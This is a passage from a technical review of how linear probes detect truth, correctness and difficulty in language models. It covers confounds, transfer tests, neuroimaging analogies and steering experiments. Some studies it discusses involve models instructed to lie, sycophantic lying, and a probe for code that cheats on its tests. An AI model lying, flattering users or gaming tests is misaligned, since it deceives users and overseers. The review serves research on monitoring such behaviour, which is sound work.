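of the trials, where d is how often the model lies under each instruction. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so γ was 1 and the labels were aliased. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% and 68.8% of trials, which gives a γ of about 0.785.

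The share of trials on which the labels agree, γ, also determines how much data a conflict test needs. To get 25 trials on which the labels disagree, a researcher needs about 25 / (1 − γ) trials in total. That is 100 trials if γ is 0.75, and 2,500 if it is 0.99. If γ is 1, the labels never disagree, so the researcher has to change the task rather than collect more data.

A probe trained to detect truth can track a correlate instead, even when the overlap between the two is low. In Lu's samples, correctness and self-judgement agreed on only 55% to 75% of answers, but the direction fitted on correctness labels still followed self-judgement.

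## Tests of transfer across tasks, domains and difficulty levels

When a probe works on material unlike its training data, this rules out only the confounds that the new material lacks. Researchers often treat such transfer as evidence that a probe reads the intended concept, because the probe can't be relying on a quirk found only in its training data. But Lu's directions transferred from maths problems to questions about films and still followed self-judgement more than correctness.

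### Cross-classification in brain imaging

*Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews experiments in which researchers train a decoder in one condition and test it in another. Suppose volunteers see an apple or a banana on some trials and touch one on others. Researchers train a decoder on activity in one brain region during the sight trials and test it on the touch trials. If it can distinguish the fruits, the region's activity differs between them in a similar way for both senses.

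Separate decoders for seen and touched fruit couldn't show that a region represents fruit the same way in both senses, because the region might contain some neurons that respond to seen fruit and others that respond to touched fruit. In an experiment by Kaplan, Man and colleagues, several regions responded to both seeing and hearing objects, but a decoder trained on one sense could identify objects from the other in only one of them, in the temporal lobe.

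Cross-classification is good at excluding confounds that the training and test conditions don't share. In *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, volunteers judged how well personality descriptions fitted various people, and a cue such as "Mother" or "Present Self" told them whom to judge. A decoder might have detected the shapes of the cue words, so the researchers trained it to distinguish "Mother" from "Queen" and tested it on "Present Self" and "Past Self". It succeeded, and it also succeeded when they swapped the training and test pairs, although the two pairs of cues look different. The researchers concluded that it had decoded social distance. But people may also find it easier to judge their mother than the Queen, and their present self than their past self, and that difference in difficulty would also transfer.

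Random assignment also fails to rule out difficulty. In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, pictures of objects stood for mental operations, and the pairing was randomized for each volunteer. A decoder that transfers between objects can't be using their appearance, but it could still be using difficulty, because a harder operation stays harder whichever object stands for it.

### Two ways to misread the result

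Kaplan and colleagues warn about shared confounds, citing Todd and colleagues. If one object attracts more attention than the other both when people see it and when they hear it, a decoder can transfer by detecting attention. The same problem arises in the example of 200 questions, where a probe that detects only the difficulty level has an AUROC of 0.81. The probe scores 0.81 again on 200 questions about a different subject with the same success rates. Difficulty is a particularly awkward confound for transfer tests of correctness probes because almost any new dataset will share it.

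A failed transfer is just as easy to misread. In 2008, one team used activity in part of the parietal lobe to decode which rock, paper, scissors move a volunteer was making or watching, but their decoder did not transfer between making and watching. Two years later, another team achieved that transfer in the same region with different actions. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the second team succeeded because it had a better way of selecting voxels. The voxels that best distinguish actions within one condition may not be the ones that both conditions share.

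A decoder can miss a signal that two conditions share. Suppose that in the training condition two classes differ by 1 standard deviation on a feature common to both conditions and by 3 on a feature specific to training, with independent noise. The best decoder weights these features in the ratio 1 to 3 and has an AUROC of 0.99. If the specific feature still varies in the new condition but carries no information about the classes, they differ by only 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32 standard deviations, along the decoder's direction, and the AUROC falls to 0.59. A decoder using only the common feature would have had an AUROC of 0.76.

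For the same reason, transfer can work in one direction but not the other, so Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions. They also recommend comparing the transferred decoder with one trained in the new condition, whose accuracy is a rough ceiling for the transferred decoder's.

### Correctness probes on seven datasets

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and tested every probe on all of them. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or maths questions.

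They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, but the best-matched pair, from two sets of factual questions, was above 0.7. The correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59. Armstrong and colleagues found even lower similarities, below 0.15 in two of three models, between their correctness directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. Their science direction worked on exam questions in similar subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

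Training on more varied data did not solve the problem of poor transfer. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the other six probes also did worse, as did a more complex classifier that could send different inputs to different small networks. With the usual cut-off, the probes trained on six datasets accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but in a fifth of the tests they accepted 69% or more. A stricter cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

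Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several unrelated geometries of truth. But their design doesn't hold difficulty fixed, and the results would look much the same if the probes decoded difficulty. A trivia question is usually hard because the fact is obscure, while a maths problem is hard because it takes many steps. A probe that detects obscure names would therefore transfer between trivia sets and fail on arithmetic. The failures to transfer count against a single correctness signal that any of these probes would find, but transfer between trivia sets doesn't establish that the trivia probes share a correctness signal.

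### More steps, with the same kind of fact

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the difficulty of statements, measured by the number of steps needed to check them. They probed four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters at the last token of each statement.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
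| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Two counts over six cities | As above, but with a number for each of two countries |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |

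In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The early-layer probe had evidently learned something like whether the city and country match, which correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

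The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along the direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along the general direction, which doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 at layer 7 and equal at layer 12. By layer 16 the general direction had the larger share. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had found their two truth directions at layer 12, so their result may describe a transitional stage in the model's processing.

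Probes transferred less well to counting. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the five-city statements were true, but the two-city probe missed most of it.

Poulis and colleagues point out that the two-city task has a shortcut. One can check "exactly 2" without counting, by asking whether both cities are in the country. A probe trained on this task may detect that all the cities match, which is little help in judging whether exactly two of five do.

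This tests whether a truth probe still works when difficulty changes. It can't show that the probe was decoding difficulty, because each task has equal numbers of true and false statements that need the same number of steps. The number of steps therefore couldn't help a probe trained on one task separate true statements from false ones.

Harder statements are also longer, so the number of steps isn't the only thing that changes. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude length as a cause. When they trained and tested separate probes on lists of three, four and five cities, the AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8 at three cities and hardly fell further. A steadier decline would be more likely if length were the main cause. They also didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of the probes' errors may come from models that miscounted.

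A probe trained on arithmetic with one operation transferred better to simple statements about cities than to arithmetic with more operations. It did much worse on two operations and worse still on three, but at the same layer its AUROC averaged 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement. The difference partly reflects a low ceiling on the arithmetic tasks, since under one of the prompts even a probe trained on three operations reached just 0.59 on new examples of the same task.

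Poulis and colleagues also tried asking the model whether each statement was correct. Probes for simple facts trained with this question pointed in directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without it. Adding the question raised the one-operation probe's average on simple facts from 0.96 to 1.0, but transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor.

### Unfamiliar wording

A transferred probe can fail even though the activations still contain the signal, as Jayabahu's frozen and refitted probes showed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing new probes on each altered version of a set of true and false statements. They altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish.

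They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token)),

where P is the probability the model gives each of the N tokens after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable. On a set of simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and did worse as perplexity rose. The same happened on three other datasets and, to varying degrees, in all the model families tested. Translation was an exception to the pattern, because it hurt the probes more than other changes although it barely raised perplexity.

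Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training text. But the original probes might have been detecting familiarity, since true statements tend to be more familiar to a model than false ones, and typos could blur that difference. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true, its answers also got worse, and by more than the linear probe's. The model probably had trouble recognising the facts in the altered text.

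Negation had almost no effect on a retrained nonlinear probe. Earlier work found that similar probes fail on negated sentences, so Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the trained probe rather than the model's representation. The reversal in Llama's early layers fits this explanation, since negated sentences required a different direction in those layers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

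Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a wider range of material, using five types of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. For most types, they had a language model write a false version of each true claim, so the true and false statements roughly matched in the difficulty of the underlying fact. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four.

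The same probes failed on sycophantic lying, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer, and paired each lie with a case where the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs.

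Both answers in a pair are to the same question, so difficulty can't help a probe tell them apart. In one version, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the honest answer was right and the sycophantic one wrong. The results were similar. In this setting, then, probes that had looked like general truth probes could barely separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

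The new setting also has a different format, since the model picks a lettered option after reading someone's biography. Format alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because comparable probes reached 0.74 on sycophancy in versions of Llama that had not been trained as chat assistants, against 0.62 and 0.59 in two chat versions. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only with stronger restrictions on the probes' weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training separates sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood inside the model, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

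Another dataset reversed the usual link between truth and the user's request with a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies here because such statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it more often ranked the false statement higher. Probes trained on the five types again scored near 0.55 on this dataset.

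### What training on everything recovers

A single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset can fail to find them. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work on a single type of statement.

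This doesn't contradict the poor results Azizian and colleagues got when they left the test dataset out of training. When they trained on all seven datasets, a single probe did only slightly worse than separate ones, but adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. If each task has its own direction, and activations vary little along the other tasks' directions, the sum will work on every task. A joint probe can therefore work on every task without detecting a signal they share. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they discuss their steering results.

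It is also unclear whether the joint probe detects truth. It is trained to favour true statements after a request for a fact and false ones after a request to play a dishonest person. What it detects must therefore depend on the prompt, and may be closer to whether a statement is what the user asked for.

### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity understates how much probes have in common. Their model has 8,192 activations at each layer, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can have quite different weights on the thousands of directions that hardly vary without this affecting their scores. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

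cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

For example, take three independent features with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 1/10. Their variance-weighted cosine similarity is 100/109, or about 0.92, because the first feature produces most of the variance in both probes' outputs.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. Probes that are nearly perpendicular, like many in the seven-dataset comparison, may therefore still rank the same statements similarly.

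The 98% is less surprising given how the weighted similarity is defined. Its numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so it is the correlation between the scores. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so its scores are close to the labels. If the other probe's scores correlate with these, it must also separate the labels.

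Ying and colleagues leave open why the relation is so close to a straight line. Part of the reason may be how correlation relates to AUROC. If one probe's scores equal the labels and the other's equal the labels plus normally distributed noise, correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie almost on a line. The measure requires a probe trained on the target domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels.

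### Erasing and steering along truth directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality. They first used INLP to extract and remove directions that worked on all the datasets. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. They then removed directions that worked on several datasets and trained new probes on one dataset at a time. These probes were still accurate on the dataset they were trained on, but mostly near chance on the others.

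They also used LEACE to erase one type of truth and retrained probes on the rest. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own type, but transferred to some types and not others. For example, erasing what predicts one type could break transfer between two other types. This suggests that the types have overlapping sets of directions.

A direction that works on only one dataset could also be an artefact of how someone wrote that dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written statements may contain spurious features. Steering, which means changing the activations along a direction and observing the effect on the output, gives some evidence about this. They shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 15 and measured

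log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

on factual questions, where the wrong answer was of the same kind as the right one, such as another person's name.

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the right answer over the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. Most specific directions raised the difference, but the one for sycophancy lowered it more than the general direction did. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the right answer and minimal when it favoured the wrong one, so steering mostly changed its confidence and didn't correct mistakes.

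Ying and colleagues infer that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. They point out that the comparison favours the specific directions, because the test consists of factual questions and most of those directions came from factual datasets. Still, if a direction works as a detector on every dataset but slightly worsens factual answers, its success as a detector is weak evidence that the model uses it to represent truth.

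### Labels that the question and answer can't predict

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove confounds from the training labels before testing transfer. They had a model answer a question, added the word "True" or "False" after its answer, and trained a probe to detect whether that word was appropriate.

| Answer | Added word | Label |
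|---|---|---|
| right | True | 1 |
| right | False | 0 |
| wrong | True | 0 |
| wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers in all four classes, neither the added word nor any property of the question and answer, including difficulty, predicts the label on its own. An easy question, for example, is as likely to have the label 1 as the label 0.

They trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. Many of the PopQA questions are about obscure subjects. The table gives AUROCs for a small neural network with these balanced labels, the same kind of network with ordinary right-or-wrong labels, and a linear probe with the balanced labels.

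| Model | Test set | Network, balanced | Network, ordinary | Linear, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
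| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The network trained on balanced labels did better in five of the six transfers. For Gemma and Llama, the one trained on ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA itself, as expected if those labels let it learn shortcuts specific to that dataset. But the two networks also take their input from different tokens, the balanced one from the added word and the ordinary one from the end of the answer. The choice of token probably matters as well, because in Qwen the ordinary network did worse even on TriviaQA, where shortcuts should have helped it.

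Balancing the labels doesn't prevent a nonlinear probe from using difficulty. The probe can detect both the difficulty and the added word, then predict 1 for an easy question with "True" or a hard question with "False". In the 200-question example, this rule is right for 160 of the 200 answers whichever word follows them, so its accuracy is still 80%. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may do something like this.

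The linear results are harder to explain this way, because no weighted sum of difficulty and the added word predicts the label. The activations must already combine the word with some information about the answer. That information could still be difficulty, for example if the model assigns "False" a higher probability after a hard question.

When Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's activations to the 16 directions with the most variation, a new network kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on PopQA. This result resembles the warning about voxel selection. Kazei also compressed activations to 16 numbers, for a sound reason, but this kind of compression can discard the part of a signal that transfers.

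### Reversing the correlation with difficulty

None of these transfer studies reverses the relation between correctness and difficulty. To do so, one could train a probe on ordinary answers, where the correct ones are mostly to easy questions, and apply it unchanged to a set where the correct ones are mostly to hard questions. The negated sentences reversed the relation between truth and the match between city and country in this way, and the early-layer probe's AUROC of about 0 on them strongly suggests that it had been detecting the match rather than truth.

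In the 200-question example, the model got 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones right. A reversed test set would have 30 right and 70 wrong answers to easy questions, and 90 right and 10 wrong answers to hard ones. Of three hypothetical probes, the first detects only correctness and scores right answers 1.5 standard deviations higher than wrong ones. The second detects only difficulty. The third probe's score rises by 1 standard deviation if the answer is right and by another 1 if the question is easy. Their AUROCs are as follows.

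| What the probe detects | Ordinary mix | Within a difficulty level | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty level | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The ordinary mix can't distinguish the correctness probe from one that detects both correctness and difficulty. Comparing answers within a difficulty level can, but a difficulty detector then scores 0.50, the same as a probe that has failed to transfer. Of these two, only the difficulty detector falls well below 0.5 in the reversed mix.

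A score near 0.5 in the reversed mix is ambiguous because the effects of correctness and difficulty may cancel out, so it is best to report the within-level score too. Görgen and colleagues showed that combining balanced designs with cross-validation can produce a score below 0.5 without any real reversal. Training the probe once on separate questions avoids this problem.

Building the test set requires many answers. With these success rates, a researcher needs about 700 answers to easy questions to find 70 wrong ones, and 300 answers to hard questions to find 90 right ones. Errors in the answer key also make up a larger share of the rare cases. If a model is right 99% of the time on easy questions and the key mislabels 1% of answers at random, half of the apparent mistakes are actually right answers.

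The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. If the researcher reverses only the correlation with difficulty for people, a probe that detects difficulty for the model could still score above 0.5 and be mistaken for a correctness probe.

A researcher can reverse the usual link between correctness and the model's own difficulty by having the model attempt each question many times, then selecting failures on questions it usually solves and successes on questions it usually fails. The researcher estimates the success rates from separate attempts. This test works only for probes that read the answer. A probe that reads earlier activations gives the same output for every attempt at a question, so if it predicts success well on ordinary questions, it will tend to score below 0.5 here even if it detects what the model knows.

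For statement truth, a researcher can train a probe on true statements about well-known facts and false statements about obscure ones, then test it on true statements about obscure facts and false statements about well-known ones. This shows whether the probe learns truth or how well known a fact is when it could learn either. To find out what an existing truth probe detects, the researcher should run it on the same test set without retraining it.

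## What a probe's direction contains and whether the model uses it

A large weight on an activation that rises with difficulty doesn't show that a probe uses difficulty. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain decoders in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and their argument holds for any linear probe. Inspecting the weights therefore can't replace testing the probe on answers where truth and difficulty conflict, even though building such a test set takes a lot of answers.

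### A weight can cancel difficulty

Suppose that one activation carries truth plus difficulty and another carries difficulty alone:

h₁ = t + d

h₂ = d.

A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ = t, so it detects truth and nothing else. It needs the second activation only to cancel the difficulty in the first. A probe with weights (1, 0) ignores the second activation, and its score is t + d, a mixture of the two. So the probe with a large weight on a pure difficulty activation is free of the confound, while the probe with no weight on it is not. (In the original example, d is a distractor such as the heartbeat.)

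A decoder can even give the larger weight to a measurement that doesn't differ between the classes. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes of brain recordings differ on the first channel but not on the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The decoder's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

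To see where a signal appears in the data, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights w into an activation pattern a. If s = w·h is the probe's score and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

a = Σw / Var(s).

Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation and the score, divided by the variance of the score. If truth and difficulty are unrelated, the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first activation carries information about truth. In simulations with 64 channels, such patterns correlated with the true layout of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, while the raw weights correlated with it at 0.44 to 0.76. Brain researchers now use this conversion in studies such as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same distinction between weights and patterns for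 concept directions in artificial neural networks.

But the pattern doesn't reveal a confound either, because it also highlights anything that correlates with the signal. In the example of 200 questions, correctness and difficulty level correlate at about −0.61. If t and d have that correlation and each has a variance of 1, the probe with weights (1, −1) still outputs exactly t, but its pattern becomes (0.39, −0.61), where the entry for the difficulty activation is larger in magnitude.

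The difference between weights and patterns also matters for steering. If a researcher adds the weights (1, −1) to the activations, h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ falls by 1, which is the same as raising t by 2 and lowering d by 1. Steering along a truth probe's weights can therefore change difficulty, even though the probe doesn't detect difficulty.

### Which parts of a truth direction affect the answer

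In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements on six subjects, affirmed and negated, and told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". Their probe was the general truth direction that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had separated from the effect of negation. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20.

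They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to one concept. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is on a given input, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features on each list shared only 22, although chance would give about 2. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. The model still always answered "True" or "False".

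| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the output, by the second list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. These results are more favourable to the probe than the paper's title suggests. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the first row by their contribution to the probe's score, without using the model's answers, and removing them changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. The ranking by alignment alone failed. It ignores how active a feature is, and a feature can be closely aligned with the probe but hardly ever active. Interpreting a decoder's weights without the covariance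 of the data is a similar mistake.

The weights can also be arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues set aside an ordinary logistic probe because its most important features depended on how strongly they penalised large weights during training. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but of the 30 features that mattered most without a penalty, 23 were still in the top 30 with a weak penalty and only 4 with the strongest.

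The experiment shows that the model uses this direction, but what the direction represents is less clear. In a breakdown of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710. Removing the 16 features that were high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that removing evidence of truth pushes answers towards "False", but most changes were likely to go in that direction anyway because the model had given so many more "True" answers. Removing features that merely promote the word "True" could also have had the same effect.

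Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so of the 90 changed answers, 74 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have been on true statements, even though true statements had received at most 45% of the "True" answers. This suggests that the effect depends on whether a statement is true. However, the instruction to lie already pushes the model towards "False" on true statements, so those answers may have been the easiest to change.

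The method also requires an autoencoder that captures the information the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a second probe, for code that cheats on its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing 50 features changed 33% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2% of its predictions on the original activations.

### Why observation is not enough

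Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing a model on natural prompts doesn't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Let F(h) be the model's output as a function of its activations, and suppose that no natural prompt varies the activations along a direction ζ. Consider a second function,

F*(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₀),

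where h₀ is the activation vector for one of the prompts. The added term is zero for every natural prompt, so F and F* give the same outputs, and every probe or correlation computed from those prompts is the same for both. But they respond differently when someone pushes h along ζ.

Researchers who have access to the model can compute its gradient, which gives the slope of F in every direction. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe on four combinations of model and autoencoder. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing, probably in part because it reads only the last token and so predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

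Tiwari and colleagues got poor results when they ranked features by gradient alone, without considering how active each feature was. Guo and colleagues instead multiplied the gradient by the size of the change, and when a feature is removed, that size depends on how active the feature was.

### Are uncertainty and correctness separate?

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used a similar method to separate correctness from uncertainty, which correlates with it. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer multiple-choice MMLU questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

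They looked for sparse features that were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and for features more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. They found some features that met both criteria, then suppressed features at the last token. The table gives the results for Llama.

| More active with | Features | Change in accuracy when suppressed |
|---|---|---|
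| Uncertainty only | 700 | Down 10.2 points for the most harmful single feature |
| Wrong answers only | 255 | Down 0.03 points on average, one feature at a time |
| Both | 102 | Up 1.1 points for 55 features together |

The last result comes from features selected because they reduced entropy without lowering accuracy on a separate half of the questions. Random features that passed the same screening raised accuracy by only 0.05 points. In Gemma, the gain was 0.2 points. In Llama, average entropy fell by 75% while accuracy hardly changed, so the main effect was on confidence.

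Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model and that the features for wrong answers are inert. They have fairly good evidence that the model can be made more confident without becoming much more accurate. Their evidence about the "wrong answers only" features is weaker, because classifiers trained on them predicted correctness at close to chance. If these features contain almost no information about correctness, suppressing them can't show whether the model uses such information.

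The category is also unstable. When Patel and colleagues divided questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's "wrong answers only" features stayed in the category, and most of the others moved to "both". They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests.

Difficulty also remains a possible confound, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. They compared right and wrong answers to different questions, so a feature associated with wrong answers might represent a hard subject, or one on which the model has a misconception. Suppressing the feature wouldn't show which it represents.

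### Making problems look easier or harder

Lee and colleagues intervened on difficulty directly. They looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose output in the last layer pointed along their difficulty probe's direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they picked the four heads that responded most to hard problems and the four that responded most to easy ones. When they doubled the "hard" heads' output and cut the "easy" heads' output to a tenth, the probe's average estimate for level 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The opposite change lowered it to 1.6.

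Lee and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads perceive difficulty. But they had selected the heads by their effect on the probe's score, so changing those heads was almost certain to change the score. They therefore ran a fairer test. They used separate problems to train the probe, choose the heads and measure the effect, and they measured it with a newly trained probe. For comparison, they made the same changes to random heads and to heads with activations of similar size. The table shows how far each intervention moved the estimated difficulty.

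| Intended change | Heads | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | Similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | Similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

Lee and colleagues' statement that the controls had much weaker or opposite effects is true of only three of the six comparisons: the "easier" change in R1-Distill-Qwen and both changes in Llama. Even in Llama, the "harder" change to the selected heads hardly moved the estimate. In Qwen, random heads lowered the estimate more than the selected heads did, and the "harder" change to the selected heads moved it slightly in the wrong direction. In R1-Distill-Qwen, heads of similar size raised the estimate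 more than twice as much as the selected heads did.

The selected heads did affect how much the models wrote. Llama wrote 267 more tokens after the "harder" change, and Qwen wrote 108 fewer after the "easier" one. But in R1-Distill-Qwen, both changes led to shorter answers than the same changes to heads of similar size. Opposite changes should have opposite effects if the models adjust their effort to the difficulty these heads represent. In an earlier test on Qwen, the "harder" change also shortened answers by 3% to 15%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as giving up early.

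Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding multiples of their difficulty probe's weights to its activations. Steering towards "easy" increased the share of MATH500 problems the model solved at every level of predicted difficulty. It also made the answers shorter and increased the amount of code in them. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

Steering along the direction clearly changes the model's output, but perhaps not by changing how hard a problem seems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while steering towards "easy" produced a proper solution. The direction might therefore control repetition or the use of code. Lugoloobi and Russell tested only one model and reported no comparison with random directions. They also steered along the probe's weights, and doing so can change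 properties that the probe doesn't detect.

### What an intervention can settle

An intervention with good controls can show that a model uses the information along a direction, but not that researchers have named the direction correctly. Suppose a model writes "I'm not sure" whenever v·h is high, where v is the direction of a probe trained to detect wrong answers. If researchers remove v, the model stops expressing doubt whether v represents "this answer is wrong" or "this question is hard", because the later layers depend only on the activations and not on the label used to train the probe.

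To decide whether to call v "correctness" or "difficulty", researchers need cases in which the two labels predict different behavior. If the model expresses doubt about right answers to hard questions but not about wrong answers to easy ones, and removing v stops this, then the model is using something closer to difficulty than to correctness.

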